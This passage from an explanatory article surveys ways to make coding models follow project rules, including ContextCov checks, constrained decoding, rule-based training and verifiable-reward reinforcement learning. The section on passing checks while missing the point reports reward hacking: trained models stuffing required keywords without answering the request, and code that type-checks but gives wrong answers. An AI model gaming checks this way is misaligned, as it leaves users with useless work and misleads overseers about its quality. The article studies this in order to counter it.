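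In one of Sharma's examples, the rules for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, forbid unnecessary parentheses around a function's only parameter. If an agent writes `(event) => {...}`, ContextCov returns the file, the line, the rule and a suggested correction, `event => {...}`.

ContextCov extracted 48,921 pieces of text from rules files in 723 popular repositories and turned them into 46,316 checks, or 64 per repository. This 95% conversion rate seems too high, since Voria and colleagues' classifier labeled only 44% of instructions as verifiable from the changed files. ContextCov can cover more because it also monitors commands and uses a judge model for about a quarter of its checks. But rules files also contain descriptions, such as lists of folders, so some of the checks probably enforce text that nobody meant as a rule.

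Nearly all the generated code was valid Python, but this doesn't show that it checks the right thing. About 24% of the checks found at least one violation in the repositories' existing code. Sharma takes this as evidence that projects have drifted from their documentation. It could equally mean that many checks are too strict, since the system deliberately interprets ambiguous rules strictly. Given the rule "Use pnpm", for example, the system blocks three other package managers throughout the project, even if the developer meant the rule for only one folder.

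Sharma also tested ContextCov with an agent on 300 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite. Compliance was 88.3% with ContextCov, 67.0% with the rules file alone, and 50.3% when a language model reviewed the agent's work instead. The language model's feedback also cost 3.4 times as much as ContextCov's. Sharma reports that the functional correctness of the agent's code did not decline, so blocking the agent's actions apparently did no harm.

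The size of the improvement is less certain, because ContextCov's own checks measured compliance. An agent that gets error messages from those checks will do better on them, even where a check doesn't match the rule. Sharma also generated rules files for the projects that had none. Rules that people wrote for their own use may be harder to convert into checks.

### Blocking tokens as the model writes

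Instead of waiting for an error, constrained decoding prevents it. Before the model adds a token, a program tests whether the text could still grow into a valid program. If it couldn't, the software sets that token's probability to zero and rescales the rest. For text *s* and a permitted token *t*, the new probability is:

P′(t | s) = P(t | s) / (total probability of all permitted tokens)

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, give an example in TypeScript. The code so far ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number, but `parseInt` requires text. Suppose that the model gives these probabilities to three ways of continuing:

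| Continuation | No restriction | Valid syntax only | Valid types too |
|---|---|---|---|
| `, 10)` | 70% | 78% | 0% |
| `.toString()` | 20% | 22% | 100% |
| `;` | 10% | 0% | 0% |

A syntax check blocks a semicolon before a function call's closing parenthesis. Passing a number where the function needs text is valid syntax, so only a check that tracks types can block it. CodeLlama 34B made this type error when it generated code without constraints.

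Mündler and colleagues built such a check for part of TypeScript. Type errors had made up 94% of the compilation errors in the models' code, and syntax errors the other 6%. The check cut compilation errors by more than half and raised the share of working programs by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, so a model that solved 50% of the problems would solve about 52% or 53% with it.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same method on the same six models and got the opposite result. The models solved fewer problems with the restriction in all 24 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. At the lowest temperature setting, where token choice is least random, Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the restriction and 72.3% with it.

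This is apparently because the checker rejects some valid TypeScript, such as calls to functions that appear later in the file. In one task, a model tried to call `isPalindrome`, which it would normally have defined further down. The checker blocked the name after `is`, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that does something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

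### A style rule that broke the model

Grammar restrictions can help when the grammar is complete. Biagiola and colleagues had three models write settings files in TOML, a simple format with lines such as `port = 80`. They tried the full TOML grammar, then versions that banned one optional feature. The table shows how often the result matched the reference answer exactly:

| Restriction | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
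|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Full grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No space before `=` | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |

The full grammar helped the smallest model a great deal. The largest made almost no syntax errors anyway, so it gained nothing.

Banning the space before `=`, which amounts to enforcing a style rule, nearly always made the 80B model fail. Almost all of its attempts ran out of time or tokens, so a limit longer than 60 seconds might have let some succeed. The prompts apparently didn't mention the ban, and the model might have done better if they had. Even so, a formatter could remove the space afterwards without interfering with generation.

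Many other rules can't be expressed in a grammar. A grammar could ban capital letters in Python names, but then the model couldn't call `setUp` or `assertEqual` from Python's own testing library. To apply the rule only to new names, the checker has to know which names already exist. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that the simple formal models behind most grammar checkers can't handle rules that depend on context in this way. A rule such as "keep the design simple" can't be written as a grammar either.

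Constrained decoding also requires control over how the model picks tokens. People who run open-weight models have that control, but users of a commercial coding agent generally don't.

### Training on generated rules

The methods described so far leave the model unchanged. Yang and colleagues, who built the IFEvalCode benchmark, instead trained a model on examples of code that follows rules. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to generate the examples in two ways.

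In forward generation, the model receives a web document about code and some rule types from a fixed list, and writes a question that includes rules of those types. It then writes an answer and two tests, one to check that the code works and one to check that it follows the rules. The team keeps only examples whose code passes both tests.

Backward generation starts with an ordinary question and answer. The model then lists rules that the answer already satisfies and adds them to the question. If the answer is a recursive function without loops, for instance, the new question can require recursion and forbid loops. This produces combinations of rules that nobody listed in advance. But the rules describe what the model wrote without being asked, so many of them probably teach it little.

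The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the results and tested it on IFEvalCode:

| Training examples | Code works | Code follows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 20.7% |
| Forward | 34.5% | 26.4% |
| Forward and backward | 38.2% | 30.4% |
| With a second round of generation | 40.3% | 34.2% |
| With a third round | 40.5% | 33.2% |

The gains stop after the second round. They may also be smaller than they look, because the paper's own scores for the eight programming languages average 28.6%, not 34.2%. The improvement over the original model would then be about 8 percentage points instead of 13.5. On the Chinese questions, the rate rose from 22.0% to 28.6%.

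Correctness improved by about 10 points, so the training seems to have made the model better at programming in general as well as at following rules. The training examples cover the same eight languages as the benchmark and use the same pair of tests, so a project with unusual rules might see less benefit.

### Rewarding rules that a program can verify

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes its better attempts more likely. They added between one and six rules to ordinary requests, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword. None was a coding rule, but a short program could check each one, as a linter does for code. The reward for an answer is:

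reward = Σᵢ wᵢ · vᵢ

Here *vᵢ* is 1 if the answer satisfies rule *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that rule. The model writes 16 answers to each request, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If four answers received rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1, the first would become more likely and the last less likely.

This can work only if the model sometimes gets the rules right by itself. *VerIF* (2025) reports that it often does. When two models had 64 attempts at each request, their success rates were more than 20% higher than with a single attempt.

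Pyatkin and colleagues then tested whether the skill carries over to rules that were not in the training data. These are their results for a version of Tülu 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rules used in training (IFEval) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| New rules (IFBench) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| General quality of answers (AlpacaEval 2) | 33.5 | 21.3 |

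The skill carries over to new rules, but the trained model still failed on them more than half the time. More variety in training helped. Models trained with five or six rules per request did better than those trained with up to three, even though the test requests had at most three.

Training carried over only partly, even within one type of rule. For instance, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models whose training included the lower range. If the same holds for code, a model that learned to keep functions to ten branches may not keep them to two.

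### Passing the check and missing the point

The drop in general quality shows the main risk. One request in Pyatkin and colleagues' paper is about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The rules require at least 972 words, certain keywords and several highlighted sections. The trained model's answer repeated the keywords in bold and didn't address the shop. This answer can score well because the checker tests only whether the rules were followed.

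The same thing can happen with code. Biagiola and colleagues tried to adapt Gemma 2 2B to their restricted version of TypeScript by rewarding any program that the type checker accepted. On one set of problems, the share of programs that compiled rose from 91.8% to 97.9%, but the share that worked fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The team attributes the fall to programs that had correct types but gave wrong answers. Qwen2.5-32B, a much larger model, hardly changed. The training and test problems came from the same benchmarks, so the improvement in compilation may not extend to new problems.

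A second reward can counteract this. Pyatkin and colleagues added a model that scores how well an answer serves the request. If *V* is the reward for the rules, *S* is the quality score and α is a threshold, the final reward *F* is:

F = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > α
F = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ α
F = V, if V ≤ 0

General quality recovered to 31.6, close to where it started. The paper describes the loss in rule-following as slight, but the model scored only 30 on new rules, so about three-quarters of its gain on them disappeared. The team stopped this run after 1,100 steps, about half the usual length, so longer training might have preserved more of the gain.

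Programmers have an advantage here because tests can measure whether code works. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes a reward that combines test results with warnings from the linter Pylint. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) uses Ruff in a similar way. For coding agents, *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes penalties for non-standard behavior at any point in a session, which could discourage breaches that leave no trace in the final code. But a model trained with fixed linter settings learns one set of conventions, so it may be no better at following a project's different conventions, and could be worse.

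*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) concludes that programs can reliably check explicit requirements, but that assessing meaning and quality still requires a judge with written criteria.

Benchmarks have the same weakness as rewards. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis measures instruction-following only by how many of IFBench's rules a model satisfies. A model may therefore score well while giving poor answers, and the paper finds evidence of this problem in leading models.

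### Which check suits which rule

Rules about layout, imports and commands need little human attention once a program enforces them. For most of the others, a program can narrow down what a person has to read:

| Type of rule | Example | Strongest available check | What a person still has to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Indent with two spaces | Formatter | Nothing, except long comments |
| Libraries | Do not import `statistics` | Linter | Nothing |
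| Commands | Never run `npm run compile` | Hook or wrapper that blocks the command | Nothing, if the agent can't get around the block |
| Programming language | Write the function in Java | Compiler for that language | Nothing, unless the languages are very similar |
| Project structure | The interface must not import from the database | Check of imports between files | Exceptions that the rule doesn't mention |
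| Names | Use snake_case | Linter | Whether the name is clear and its words are separated |
| Numerical limits | At most two branches per function | Linter | Whether the code became worse to meet the limit |
| Language of comments | Write comments in English | Script that finds other alphabets | Text in languages with the same alphabet |
| Speed | Run in O(n log n) time | Timing on growing inputs | Borderline results |
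| Documentation | Describe what each function does | Linter, for presence and format | Whether the description is true |
| Code quality | Make the code readable | Judge model | The code itself |
| Design principles | Do not use another component's stored data | Judge model that issues warnings | Every warning, and important changes without one |
| Human approval | A manager must approve this step | Access controls that stop the agent | The request, before approving it |
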